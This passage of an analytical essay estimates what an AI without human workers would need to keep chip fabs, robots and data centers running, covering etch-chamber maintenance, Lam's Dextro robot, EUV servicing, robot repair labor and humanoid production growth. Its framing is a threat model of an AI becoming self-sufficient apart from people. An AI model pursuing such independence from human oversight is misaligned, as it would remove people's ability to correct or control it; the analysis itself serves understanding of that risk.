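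Chipmakers need this precision because errors compound over many steps. If each of 1,000 steps spoils one chip in 1,000, only 37% of the chips survive, but if each step spoils one in 10,000, 90% survive. Moving wafers around a modern fab is at Level 3 or 4 on Microsoft's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 4. That is well ahead of almost any other physical work in compute infrastructure.

### The people who remain

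TSMC had 83,825 employees at the end of 2024. The table also shows TSMC's workforce scaled down to a fab of 2,000 people, about the number of permanent jobs the company planned for each of its first three Arizona fabs. The descriptions of the work are general.

| Group | Employees | Share | In a fab of 2,000 | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8,737 | 10% | 210 | Running shifts, departments and projects |
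| Professionals | 40,477 | 48% | 970 | Process engineering, equipment engineering, research |
| Assistants | 10,207 | 12% | 240 | Office and production support |
| Technicians | 24,404 | 29% | 580 | Watching, operating and maintaining machines |

A fab probably has a larger share of technicians than the company as a whole, because the company's total includes researchers and head office staff. But technicians don't do all the manual work. In a job advertisement, TSMC says its equipment engineers, who need a university degree, work on the production line, maintaining the machines and diagnosing and fixing their problems. Process engineers mostly study data and adjust the machines' recipes, which an AI could do without a robot.

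The count also leaves out the service engineers toolmakers send to their customers' fabs. Lam Research of California, one of the largest toolmakers, sells machines that etch wafers and deposit material on them. Its customer support business brought in nearly $2.5 billion in the June quarter of 2026, or 37% of its revenue, according to Statementdog's transcript of the company's earnings call, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). That figure covers spare parts and upgrades as well as service, all of which a fab would lose without its suppliers.

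An AI would need only a tiny part of TSMC's output. By the end of 2025 TSMC had more than 90,000 employees and the capacity to make over 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers a year, or about 190 per employee. The population of a million AI chips imagined at the start would need 50,000 replacements a year. About 60 of the largest chips fit on one wafer. If half of them worked, 50,000 chips would take about 1,700 wafers, which is less than an hour of TSMC's capacity. (Memory chips come from other fabs and would add to this.)

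The labor wouldn't shrink in proportion, because even a very small fab needs at least one working machine of every kind and someone or something able to repair each of them. It also needs the vacuum pumps, gas scrubbers and water purifiers on the floors below, which require much the same maintenance as the pumps and valves in a power plant.

### Cleaning a plasma etch chamber

A plasma etcher carves patterns into a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas. The plasma also erodes the chamber's parts and leaves a polymer film on its walls. If the film gets too thick, flakes fall on the wafers, so a crew has to open the chamber regularly to clean it. The details vary from tool to tool, but a full clean goes roughly like this.

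| Step | What happens | What it takes | Who or what does it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and isolate | Empty the chamber, flush out toxic gas, lock off gas and power | Following a strict order | Software and technicians |
| Vent | Let in clean nitrogen until the pressure matches the room | Filling slowly, so that flakes don't fly up | Software |
| Open | Lift off the lid and upper parts | Raising a heavy load straight up without scraping the seals | Technicians with a hoist |
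| Remove worn parts | Take out the edge ring, liners and gas plate | A gentle grip on brittle parts | Technicians, or a robot for some parts |
| Clean | Remove the polymer and wipe the surfaces | Reaching everywhere without scratching a coating | Technicians, or a robot for the side walls |
| Fit new parts | Center each part and press it into place | Precision of around a tenth of a millimeter or better | Technicians, or a robot for some parts |
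| Close | Fit new seals and tighten the bolts in stages, in a crossing pattern | The same torque on every bolt | Technicians, or a robot for some bolts |
| Leak test | Pump out the air, close the valves and watch the pressure | Finding the leak if there is one | Software measures, technicians search |
| Requalify | Run plasma on test wafers, then check etch rate, evenness and particles | Judging whether the results are good enough | Mostly software, with engineers for odd results |

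The leak test uses a simple formula:

leak rate = chamber volume × pressure rise / time

If the pressure in a 50-liter chamber rises by 0.1 pascals in a minute, the leak rate is about 0.00008 pascal cubic meters per second, which is around the limit for many etchers. This pressure test gives a robot a clear pass or fail, as checking a network link does after a repair. Finding the leak is harder. A technician sprays a little helium around one seal after another until a detector picks up helium inside the chamber. The cause may be a hair under a seal or a scratch too fine to see.

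A badly placed part can damage many wafers. For example, the edge ring surrounds the wafer and keeps the plasma even near the rim. If the ring is off center, the outermost chips are damaged first, and the outer centimeter of a 12-inch wafer makes up 13% of its area. If test wafers don't reveal the error and the chamber etches 15 wafers an hour for eight hours before anyone notices, 120 wafers are at risk. As finished advanced wafers, they could have sold for around $2 million in total.

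Contamination can cost far more when it comes from a shared supply. In early 2019, substandard photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that coats wafers before printing, reduced TSMC's quarterly revenue by about $550 million.

People contaminate fabs by shedding skin, hair and fibers, even in full cleanroom suits. A fab run by robots could be cleaner if the robots' joints and cables didn't shed particles or lubricant.

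### Lam's Dextro robot

Lam began selling a maintenance robot for etchers, called Dextro, in December 2024. It is an arm on a cart that someone guides to the machine and docks. An engineer or technician then operates it remotely. As Oitzman (2024), in *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*, described it, the first version did three jobs on two series of Lam etchers:

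- It installs replaceable parts and presses them into place, with more than twice the accuracy of a person.
- It tightens the bolts that seal the vacuum. When people do this, up to 5% of the work contains errors.
- It removes polymer from the side walls without anyone having to take the lower chamber apart. People who do this by hand wear heavy breathing equipment.

All of these figures come from Lam, and they are hard to interpret. "Twice the accuracy" doesn't give the size of the error in either case. The 5% could refer to bolts or to whole jobs. If each of 12 bolts had a 5% chance of being wrong, 46% of jobs would contain at least one bad bolt.

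Oitzman also writes that the maintenance tasks need repeatability finer than a micron. Dextro's arm is a standard UR5e from Universal Robots, which has a specified repeatability of about 30 microns. Lam's special tools on the end of the arm may provide the rest of the precision by aligning against the chamber, or Oitzman's figure may be imprecise. The arm can reach 85 centimeters and lift 5 kilograms, which is enough for a ring or a torque wrench but not for a heavy chamber lid.

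Dextro saves little time on each chamber. The robot takes up to 30 minutes per job, including docking, and the same job takes two to four times as long by hand. If each chamber needs one such job a month, the robot saves 30 to 90 minutes out of about 730 hours, which adds at most 0.2% to the chamber's running time. The larger benefit must come from getting the job right the first time, because a failed requalification means opening the chamber again. A Samsung vice president in charge of etching for memory chips praised the robot for this reason, saying that error-free maintenance helped to improve yield and reduce variation. Price (2024), in *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*, adds that the robot lowers the risk of contamination.

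Lam has since extended Dextro to more tools and tasks. By March 2026 the robot worked on eight types of tool, up from six a quarter earlier, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). A new version has ten times the computing power in a smaller cart. On the call for the June quarter, Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, said the number of maintenance tasks it could automate had doubled since the start of the year, and that the robots were spreading from flash-memory fabs to fabs that make DRAM, a computer's working memory. He described adoption as rapid but said the rollout of Dextro and related services was in its "very early stages", according to the Statementdog transcript.

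When Lam launched Dextro, it said "multiple" advanced fabs around the world were using the robot. It did not say how many robots or sites there were, how many jobs failed, or how often an operator had to step in. Dextro is at Level 2 because a person operates it. It still provides better evidence than most of the data center robots, because it does real maintenance on expensive production machines and customers keep buying it.

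Such work requires few robots. Lam says one Dextro can service up to 100 chambers once a month. At that rate, about 400 robots could cover the more than 40,000 chambers Lam has installed worldwide for one branch of etching alone. This estimate assumes that the robot would suit all of those chambers. Each visit would still cover only some of the steps in the table, and people would have to do the rest.

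### Avoiding the repair, and carrying things

In some etchers, the arm that loads wafers can also replace a worn edge ring through the same slot. The chamber stays under vacuum, so nobody has to vent, open or leak test it. Eliminating a manual step this way is probably easier than teaching a robot to do it, but it works only for parts that fit through the slot.

TSMC's newer robots mostly carry things and patrol its facilities. *Robotics Automation Engineer*, a TSMC job advertisement, describes a position in Arizona supporting such robots, including self-driving carts, drones and arms. TSMC's annual report also describes wearable devices that let remote colleagues help a worker on site. These devices could matter more for automation than the carts, because they can record what an experienced technician looks at and does during a repair.

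### Servicing extreme ultraviolet machines

The most difficult machines in a fab use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Each weighs well over 100 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts.

To make EUV light, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into plasma. Air and glass absorb this light, so it travels through a vacuum and bounces off mirrors, first to the mask that carries the pattern and then to the wafer. Tin debris slowly dulls the mirror that collects the light. Flowing hydrogen removes much of the tin, but service engineers eventually have to replace the mirror. They also replace the unit that produces the droplets, parts of the laser, and worn components in the stages that move the mask and wafer.

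ASML designed many of these parts as modules that engineers can remove whole with special lifting equipment. Software then does much of the realignment. Swapping a module suits robots better than freeing a seized turbine bolt, and since the machines are nearly identical, a skill learned on one would transfer to the others. The work is still at Level 0 or 1, however. Only a few hundred EUV machines are in use, so a robot would get little practice, and mistakes are expensive. A machine that prints 200 wafers an hour loses 4,800 wafer exposures for every day it is down.

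ASML's engineers also depend on parts that no fab can make. Zeiss, a German company, supplies the mirrors, which it polishes to within a fraction of a nanometer. Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers. ASML has about 5,000 suppliers. Japanese companies dominate the supply of photoresist and of the blank plates for masks. TSMC lists its main materials as wafers, chemicals, printing materials, gases and polishing supplies, and identifies five suppliers of each by letter only.

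Fabs can survive the loss of some suppliers for a time. In 2022, Russia's invasion stopped production at two Ukrainian companies that had supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers of older printing machines. Chipmakers kept going by using stockpiles, recycling neon and buying from other producers. Neon was easier to replace than Zeiss's products would be, because it can be stored for years and other producers already knew how to purify it, while no other company could take over Zeiss's work.

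An AI could use older lithography machines instead of EUV, as Chinese chipmakers have done to make fairly advanced chips. It would have to repeat more steps for each layer, and the chips would need more electricity for the same amount of computing.

### Would the knowledge survive the people?

Lee proposed a thought experiment in which everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

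His example of settings is probably the weakest part of the argument. The machines store their recipes, and controllers like the one described above record every correction. TSMC has also worked hard to record what its employees know. The company says they registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, or about 50,000 a year. Many are surely minor, and a short database entry can leave out what its author found obvious. But an AI with access to the company's computers would start with far more information than textbooks contain.

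Chipmakers don't assume their written knowledge is complete. For decades Intel has followed a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which a new fab reproduces the equipment and methods of the original, down to details that seem irrelevant. Engineers adopted it because they couldn't always tell which details affected the chips.

#### Restarts and withdrawals

Every fab that has restarted after a shutdown has had experienced staff to do it. A winter storm in February 2021 shut down Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, which took about six weeks to return to normal. The next month, a fire damaged 23 machines at the chipmaker Renesas's fab in Naka, Japan. As many as 1,600 people a day worked on the repairs, many of them from suppliers and customers, and production took about three months to recover. An AI restarting a fab without expert help would probably take longer.

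In October 2022, new US export rules led American toolmakers to withdraw their engineers from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese maker of flash memory. The company kept producing, and by early 2025 it was selling chips with more layers than before. That counts against the idea that a fab soon fails without its suppliers' staff. But Yangtze Memory still had thousands of its own engineers, and it could buy parts and hire help elsewhere in China.

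#### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab was a test of whether the company could transfer its workers' knowledge to another country. TSMC began building in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough workers with the skills to install the equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to Arizona, and hundreds of American engineers trained in Taiwan for a year or more. TSMC reports that the fab began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024. A TSMC executive said that the fab's early yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan.

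So new staff in a new place learned to run an advanced fab well in about four years. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning to do so takes decades, although the new staff needed teachers, and in 2024 around half of the site's employees had come from Taiwan. Lee suspected that the difficulty of transferring such expertise held back American chip production more than any shortage of labor did, and the delay over installing equipment partly supports his view.

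People who can teach fab work are still scarce. TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* cites a DigiTimes report that TSMC had already sent out almost all the teams it could spare from Taiwan. An AI would have a great advantage over TSMC here, because it could copy a trained robot's skills to other robots instead of training each one.

#### Learning for profit

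Cotra's first reply to Lee was that companies will already have trained AI on this profitable work. Lee wondered how profitable automating it would be, since replacing workers saves only their salaries if they don't limit a fab's output. Collier and Cotra answered that demand for AI chips was outpacing TSMC's capacity, and that trained people were a bottleneck in building more fabs.

Lam's experience mostly supports Cotra's view. Lam's customers are buying robots during a shortage of chips, and Archer said the benefits were better availability and higher output. Toolmakers also have a commercial reason to record how good maintenance is done, and a robot can log the torque on each bolt it tightens. Such logs capture some of the feel of the job, which written instructions leave out.

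The incentive to automate is much weaker further up the supply chain. A company that trains a robot to service etch chambers can spread the cost across 40,000 of them, but the final polishing of EUV mirrors employs few people at a single company, which guards its methods closely. Even the general-purpose robots that Cotra expects would need knowledge that TSMC, Lam, ASML and Zeiss each keep secret.

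#### Learning by trial and error

Cotra's other reply was that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the work by trial and error. In a fab, processing time limits how fast it could learn, because a wafer takes about three months to go through the whole process. According to VectorShift's machine-written summary of a TSMC earnings call, a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. Those one to two years allow only four to eight consecutive runs through the process.

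Engineers avoid some of this delay by running wafers through only a few steps before measuring them. An AI could test many settings at once on different wafers and learn more from each result than people do. But it couldn't make the wafers move much faster, and some experiments do lasting damage. Putting a wafer with exposed copper in the wrong machine can contaminate the machine and ruin the transistors on later wafers.

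Physical maintenance is better suited to trial and error, because technicians can check their work within hours using leak tests and test wafers. TSMC's job advertisement for equipment engineers requires no experience. If graduates can learn the work on the job, not all of it can depend on decades of practice, though graduates can ask colleagues for help.

Years therefore seem more likely than decades for a fab whose machines, recipes and spare parts were intact, provided the AI's robots could do the manual work. Building new EUV machines is more likely to take decades. ASML and its partners took about 20 years to get from early research to volume chip production in 2019. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The team included former ASML engineers and had used parts from older ASML machines.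 People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first working chips.

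## Building and repairing the robots themselves

An AI that used robots for the manual work in fabs, mines, power plants and data centers would also have to build and repair those robots. An AI without people could abandon farms, schools and hospitals, but it would have to run the factories that make motors, gears and batteries for its robots.

### The parts of a robot

Most of a humanoid's precision parts are in its joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little torque, so a joint needs gears that reduce the speed and increase the torque. It also needs bearings that keep the turning parts in line and a sensor that measures the joint's angle. A humanoid with 40 joints has about 40 motors, so ten million such robots would need about 400 million.

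| Part | Main ingredients | What makes it hard to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Copper wire, steel sheets, magnets | Packing the wire tightly into a small space |
| Magnets | Rare earths, iron, boron | Separating the rare earths, then handling a powder that can catch fire in air |
| Gears and screws | Hardened steel | Grinding the teeth to within a few thousandths of a millimeter |
| Bearings | Very clean steel | Making every ball almost perfectly round and the same size |
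| Batteries | Lithium, graphite, copper, aluminum | Coating thin layers evenly in very dry air |
| Sensors | Silicon, glass, metal | Calibrating each one |
| Computer | Advanced chips | Everything a fab does |

The machines that grind gears and bearings contain gears, bearings, motors and chips of their own, so this supply chain is also circular.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, thinks the parts are too ordinary to hold robots back for long. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a humanoid contains roughly the same things as a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. If built in the numbers a carmaker builds cars, it should cost tens of thousands of dollars. Unitree, a Chinese company, already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500.

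The comparison with cars works well for batteries and electronics, but less well for joints. A humanoid needs dozens of small gear sets that are light, have almost no play and survive a fall. Carmakers' suppliers have much of the skill needed to make them, and some are entering the business. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* lists a €400 million bet on humanoids by Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts.

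### The labor balance

A robot workforce has to repair and replace its own members before it can do anything else. Suppose each hour that a robot works costs *m* hours of repair labor, including the labor of making spare parts. Building a robot and all its parts takes *h* hours of robot labor, and the robot works for *T* hours before it wears out. Each working hour then costs the workforce

m + h/T

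hours of labor. At 1, the robots do nothing but maintain and replace each other. Above 1, the fleet shrinks. The share of labor left for data centers, mines and everything else is 1 − m − h/T.

Prices give a rough idea of *h*. If the whole price of a $30,000 robot went on wages of $30 an hour, the robot would contain 1,000 hours of work. The same calculation for the $150,000 of parts in Agility's Digit gives 5,000 hours. Counting profit as wages inflates these estimates, but assuming $30 an hour lowers them, because many workers in the supply chain earn less.

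The other values in this example are assumptions. The short-lived robot fails every 100 hours, needs 20 hours of labor per repair and lasts 2,000 hours. The long-lived robot fails every 1,000 hours, needs 10 hours of labor per repair and lasts 20,000 hours, which is about the lifetime Agility plans for a Digit.

| Robot | Repair (m) | Replacement (h/T) | Total | Left for other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
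| Short-lived, 1,000 hours to build | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Short-lived, 5,000 hours to build | 0.20 | 2.50 | 2.70 | None |
| Long-lived, 1,000 hours to build | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 94% |
| Long-lived, 5,000 hours to build | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 74% |

To do a million robots' worth of work outside the robot industry, an AI would need 3.3 million of the cheaper short-lived robots or about 1.1 million of the cheaper long-lived ones. No number of the more expensive short-lived robots would be enough.

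Slow robots make the balance worse, because *m* and *h* are measured in hours of robot labor. If robots worked at half human speed, both would double. The total for the cheaper short-lived robot would rise from 0.70 to 1.40, and its fleet would shrink no matter how many robots it started with. The total for the cheaper long-lived robot would rise only from 0.06 to 0.12.

This also limits Lee's suggestion that an AI needing only a thousand humanoids could keep repairing or replacing them as they broke. The balance is no easier for a small fleet than for a large one, and probably harder, because a factory that makes a few hundred robots a year is inefficient. The advantage of a small fleet is that it could run for years on spare parts people had left behind.

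Conventional automation helps by lowering *h*. A machine that grinds gears unattended all night adds very little labor to each robot, apart from the work of building and maintaining the machine.

### Robots on the assembly line

Robots have built other robots for decades. At the Japanese company Fanuc, robot arms have assembled new arms since 2001, and parts of its factory can reportedly run unattended for up to 30 days. Industrial arms suit such a factory because they have few joints and their designs change slowly.

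Humanoid makers are now setting up lines of this kind. UBTECH, a Chinese company, opened a factory in Liuzhou on September 12, 2026, with a target of more than 10,000 robots a year, some legged and some wheeled. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news report, describes how the factory works. Automated stations drive more than 2,000 screws and other fasteners of about 50 types into each robot, and record the torque and angle. UBTECH's own wheeled robots unload pallets, pick parts, refill bins and carry things between stations. Each finished robot spends more than four hours exercising its joints, walking and carrying loads, and then passes through a tunnel where cameras inspect it.

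The factory's planned pace is one robot every ten minutes. At that rate, it would need about 1,700 hours to make 10,000 robots, or one eight-hour shift a day for 208 days. Running around the clock, it could in theory make more than 50,000 a year. But UBTECH has confirmed this pace only in a simulation and during a very recent start-up. The summary doesn't include the number of people who work there.

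Robots at Liuzhou mostly carry parts and tighten screws, which are also the jobs robots do best elsewhere. Threading cables through a robot's arm is more like the server-rack work that robots struggle with. When a robot fails its four-hour test, someone also has to open it and find the fault.

Even a fully automatic assembly line would remove only a small part of the labor. If 100 people worked on a line that finished six robots an hour, each robot would take about 17 hours of their time, or less than 2% of the 1,000 hours assumed above. Nearly all the rest goes into producing the parts and materials. Tesla and Figure also plan production lines that use robots, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, but the same limit would apply to them.

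### Robots that service robots

A humanoid can change its own battery, which is the simplest kind of upkeep. In July 2025 UBTECH showed its Walker S2, one of the models on the Liuzhou line, removing a spent battery from its own back and fitting a charged one in about three minutes. The company designed the battery, the robot and the charging stand for this swap. Designers could make other parts easier to swap too. A forearm attached with one latch and one connector would be much easier for another robot to replace than one attached with a dozen small screws.

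Engineers at Columbia University took this idea further in 2025 with simple rods that crawl and join end to end with magnets. Structures made of these rods can take in parts from other robots and shed broken ones. The rods have no hands and do no useful work, but they show how much easier repair is when a machine consists of a few identical pieces. A robot repairing a humanoid would need to handle all of its many different, closely packed pieces.

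A useful test would be to give a humanoid robot a broken humanoid and a shelf of spare parts, then measure how often the broken robot returned to service and how many hours the repair took. Repeating the test across common faults would measure much of *m* directly. Data on the labor of making the spare parts would have to come from the factories.

AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, has a large enough fleet to collect such data. It had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The company told the newspaper that building a prototype, designing for mass production and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". Its production figures are good evidence that it can design for mass production, but they don't show how many of the 20,000 robots still work.

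### How many robots exist, and where they went

Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The lowest, from TechNode (2026), is about 19,100 worldwide. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. A Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone, according to Tao and Zhang (2026) in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*. The counts probably differ because "humanoid" is vaguely defined, particularly for small robots and robots on wheels.

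Humanoid robot shipments kept growing in the third quarter. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months. The third-quarter figure is about 45% higher than the quarterly average for the first half. Most of the increase came from parks, shops and other public places.

Few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year, applied to a total of 22,000, gives these approximate numbers:

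| Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, research and recording training data | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Service and guiding visitors | About 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

TechNode's figures look quite different, with more than 70% of shipments going to "industrial and commercial" uses. A robot that a company rents out to dance at a shopping mall might count as commercial, which would explain much of the difference. Counterpoint counted about 4,000 robots going to factories and warehouses in six months, including those in pilot projects.

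American makers of humanoid robots trail Chinese makers much more in shipments than in publicity. Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, while China's AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026). Tesla is converting part of its car factory in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus robot.

There are far more conventional robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 5 million industrial robots operating in factories in 2025, up 9% in a year (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. In a separate count, the IFR found that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

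Most of the 5 million industrial robots couldn't repair a pump, because they can't travel to it. They could help an AI build robots that can, and they suggest that those robots could be durable, since the IFR has traditionally assumed that an industrial robot works for 12 years. But their number is growing slowly. The IFR expects annual installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. At that rate, annual installations would take about ten years to double.

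### Counting the doublings

Counterpoint projects more than 50,000 humanoid shipments for 2026, about three times the 16,000 it counted for 2025. If output starts at 50,000 and doubles every year, the total built after *n* more years is

50,000 × (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

The table gives the year in which the total would pass each milestone, with a slower case for comparison.

| Robots built in total | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every two years |
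|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2030 (4 years) | 2032 (6 years) |
| 10 million | 2033 (7 years) | 2038 (12 years) |
| 100 million | 2036 (10 years) | 2045 (19 years) |

Short-lived robots would barely delay these dates while output was doubling every year. If each robot lasted two years, the last two years' production would make up three quarters of all the robots ever built, so the working fleet would reach each number at most a year later. But once growth stopped, maintaining a fleet of 100 million robots would take 50 million replacements a year if each lasted two years, compared with 10 million if each lasted ten.

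Market forecasts start between the two cases and then fall toward the slower one. IDC (2026) expects more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, compared with 800,000 if shipments doubled every year. China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) reports that Omdia forecasts about 2.6 million shipments in 2035. Yearly doubling would give ten times as many. Steady growth to Omdia's figure would mean shipments doubling about every 19 months and totaling roughly 7 million robots by the end of 2035.

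However, recent forecasts have been too low. Morgan Stanley has raised its estimate for China's sales in 2026 from 14,000 to 28,000 and then to 50,000, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Counterpoint once expected total installations to reach 100,000 in 2027. With about 66,000 built in 2025 and 2026 alone, the total would reach 100,000 in 2027 even if output fell that year.

Electric cars are an encouraging precedent. Their sales doubled about every 17 months for 11 years, from roughly 50,000 in 2011 to about 10 million in 2022. But electric cars could do an ordinary car's job from the start, and buyers already knew what they wanted them for.

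That difference suggests that a lack of demand is most likely to end the trend in humanoids. Theme parks, laboratories and companies that record training data can use tens of thousands of robots, but surely not tens of millions. Output can keep doubling for long only if robots become useful in factories, warehouses or homes, and the reliability and workplace trials described earlier don't yet guarantee that.

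Parts could also run short, though some are much scarcer than others. In the fast case, factories would make 51 million robots in 2036. Suppose each robot contained 3 kilograms of rare earth magnets, a 2 kilowatt-hour battery and one chip the size of the biggest AI chips. The table compares what these robots would need with production in the mid-2020s.

| Part | Needed for 51 million robots | Compared with production in the mid-2020s |
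|---|---|---|
| Magnets | About 150,000 tonnes | Around half or more of world output |
| Batteries | About 100 gigawatt-hours | Less than a tenth of world output |
| Chips | About 1.7 million wafers | About a tenth of TSMC's total capacity |

Magnets are the most worrying of these because their production is concentrated in China. In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for some of them, and Elon Musk said this had affected Tesla's Optimus robot. Motors that work without such magnets are larger, and robots that use them would need bigger batteries.

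### Binder's yearly doubling and Lee's 10 to 20 years

Binder gets to yearly doubling by a different route, without extrapolating robot sales. He asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all its work and it reinvested its output in more machines. For an economy with a single industry, a simplified version of his method is

g = (1 − a)/k − d

Here *a* is the share of output that production uses up as materials and energy, *k* is the amount of machinery and buildings, including robots, needed to produce one unit of output a year, and *d* is the share of that machinery and buildings that wears out each year. With illustrative values of *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.63 and *d* = 0.1, *g* is about 0.69, and an economy that grows continuously at that rate doubles in a year.

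Binder uses 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate the fastest rate at which all of them could expand together. At that rate, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Forethought, a research group that interviewed Binder about his work on this "industrial explosion", says the result holds even under conservative assumptions.

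Growth would be slower if the economy also served people. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants cost more to build. More expensive ores would make little difference, since mining is only about 1% of output.

Binder's result would hold even with quite poor robots. Robots and computer chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive would barely change the growth rate. A robot that wears out in a tenth of the time costs the economy about the same as one that is ten times as expensive, so much shorter working lives would also have little effect. This argument doesn't cover a robot that has to go back to the factory every week, as Lee fears, if each visit takes a large amount of work.

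He starts from a much more demanding assumption, an AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, and argues that it could also operate robots. Industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human arms, and people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. These examples are good evidence that simple grippers can do useful work under skilled control, but people maintained all of these machines.

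The 402 industries are also averages. A table that treats chipmaking as one or a few industries can't show that ASML depends on a single company for its mirrors. If that company stopped working, the real economy might stop producing advanced chips, but the model would show only a small loss of output in a large sector.

Binder argues that if one task in 20 still needed people, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This argument is strong for an economy that includes people, but it doesn't apply to a self-sufficient AI, which would have nobody to do that task.

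Lee's estimate sounds far more cautious than Binder's, but it fits similar growth rates, at least for 100 million robots. In his debate with Cotra, Lee said it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a first prototype with a person's abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. The table above reaches 100 million in 10 years if output doubles every year and in 19 if it doubles every two years.

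Cotra asked Lee whether a clear trend of yearly doubling would be worth extrapolating. Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes very predictable once it has begun to scale up, but he had a reservation about repair. Manufacturing costs tend to fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. If they fell by 15% each time, ten doublings would cut the cost of a robot from $150,000 to about $30,000.

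Binder expects a faster start than Lee. He thinks investors would put a lot of money into robots once AI could run them, and that production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Production would have to double every eight months to grow from 50,000 robots a year to 10 million in five years. Humanoid output grew at about that pace in 2026, but from a tiny base. Binder also expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time.

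The larger disagreement is over when to start counting. Lee starts when a robot body can do what a human body can, and he doesn't think anyone is close to building one. Binder starts when AI is good enough, because he considers the hardware mostly adequate already. If Binder is right, the humanoids now dancing in theme parks are among the first robots in the workforce, though many are child-sized and would struggle to lift a server.

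## Redesigning the work, or directing people to do it

A small humanoid wouldn't have to lift a server if the rack and a wheeled lift held the weight. Robots struggle with many jobs partly because people designed the equipment for human hands, and its owners could redesign it. An AI could also rely on machines that each do one job, or keep some people to do what its robots can't. More speculatively, it could replace conventional robots with biological or microscopic machines.

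### A rack without cables

In September 2025 the Japanese telecom company SoftBank announced a server rack without cables. Each server sits in an adapter that carries its power, network and cooling connections. When a robot pushes the adapter into a slot, metal clips close on a bar that supplies electricity, an optical connector joins the network, and a coupling connects the coolant. Engineers call such connectors "blind-mate" because they line themselves up. If the robot is a little off target, part of the rack can shift to guide the adapter in, according to an interview with the project's leader (SoftBank, 2025).

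This design relies on the rack, rather than the robot, for precision. When a robot plugs in a transceiver, the hardest steps are feeling the first contact and correcting the angle. In SoftBank's rack, metal guides replace both steps. Two robots install the server, and neither needs fingers. One brings the server in a container, and the other lifts it, finds the slot with a camera and lasers, and pushes it in.

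SoftBank found that no product on the market allowed full automation, so it designed the rack with manufacturers. The adapter accepts standard 19-inch servers and the rack follows an industry specification, which should make the design easier for other companies to adopt. As of December 2025, SoftBank had not yet tested how reliably the connections worked, but it planned to do so at a data center under construction in Tomakomai, in northern Japan. People still have to lay the fiber between racks.

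Smaller changes could help too. Hong and colleagues at Microsoft want hardware redesigned to reduce its variety. For example, a standard pull tab for optical transceivers would make the robots' job easier without changing the electronics.

The Microsoft researchers also expect that fully automated halls would no longer be designed around people. Owners could pack the equipment more densely and use efficient network layouts that are now too complicated to wire by hand. But it would be harder for people to get in and help when the robots failed.

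### Swapping whole servers

A cableless rack makes it practical to replace an entire server instead of repairing it in place. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Google's repair system, reports that an AI server has more than 100 replaceable parts, with several possible repairs for each. Whichever repair a server needed, the robot in the data hall would only have to pull that server out and push another in.

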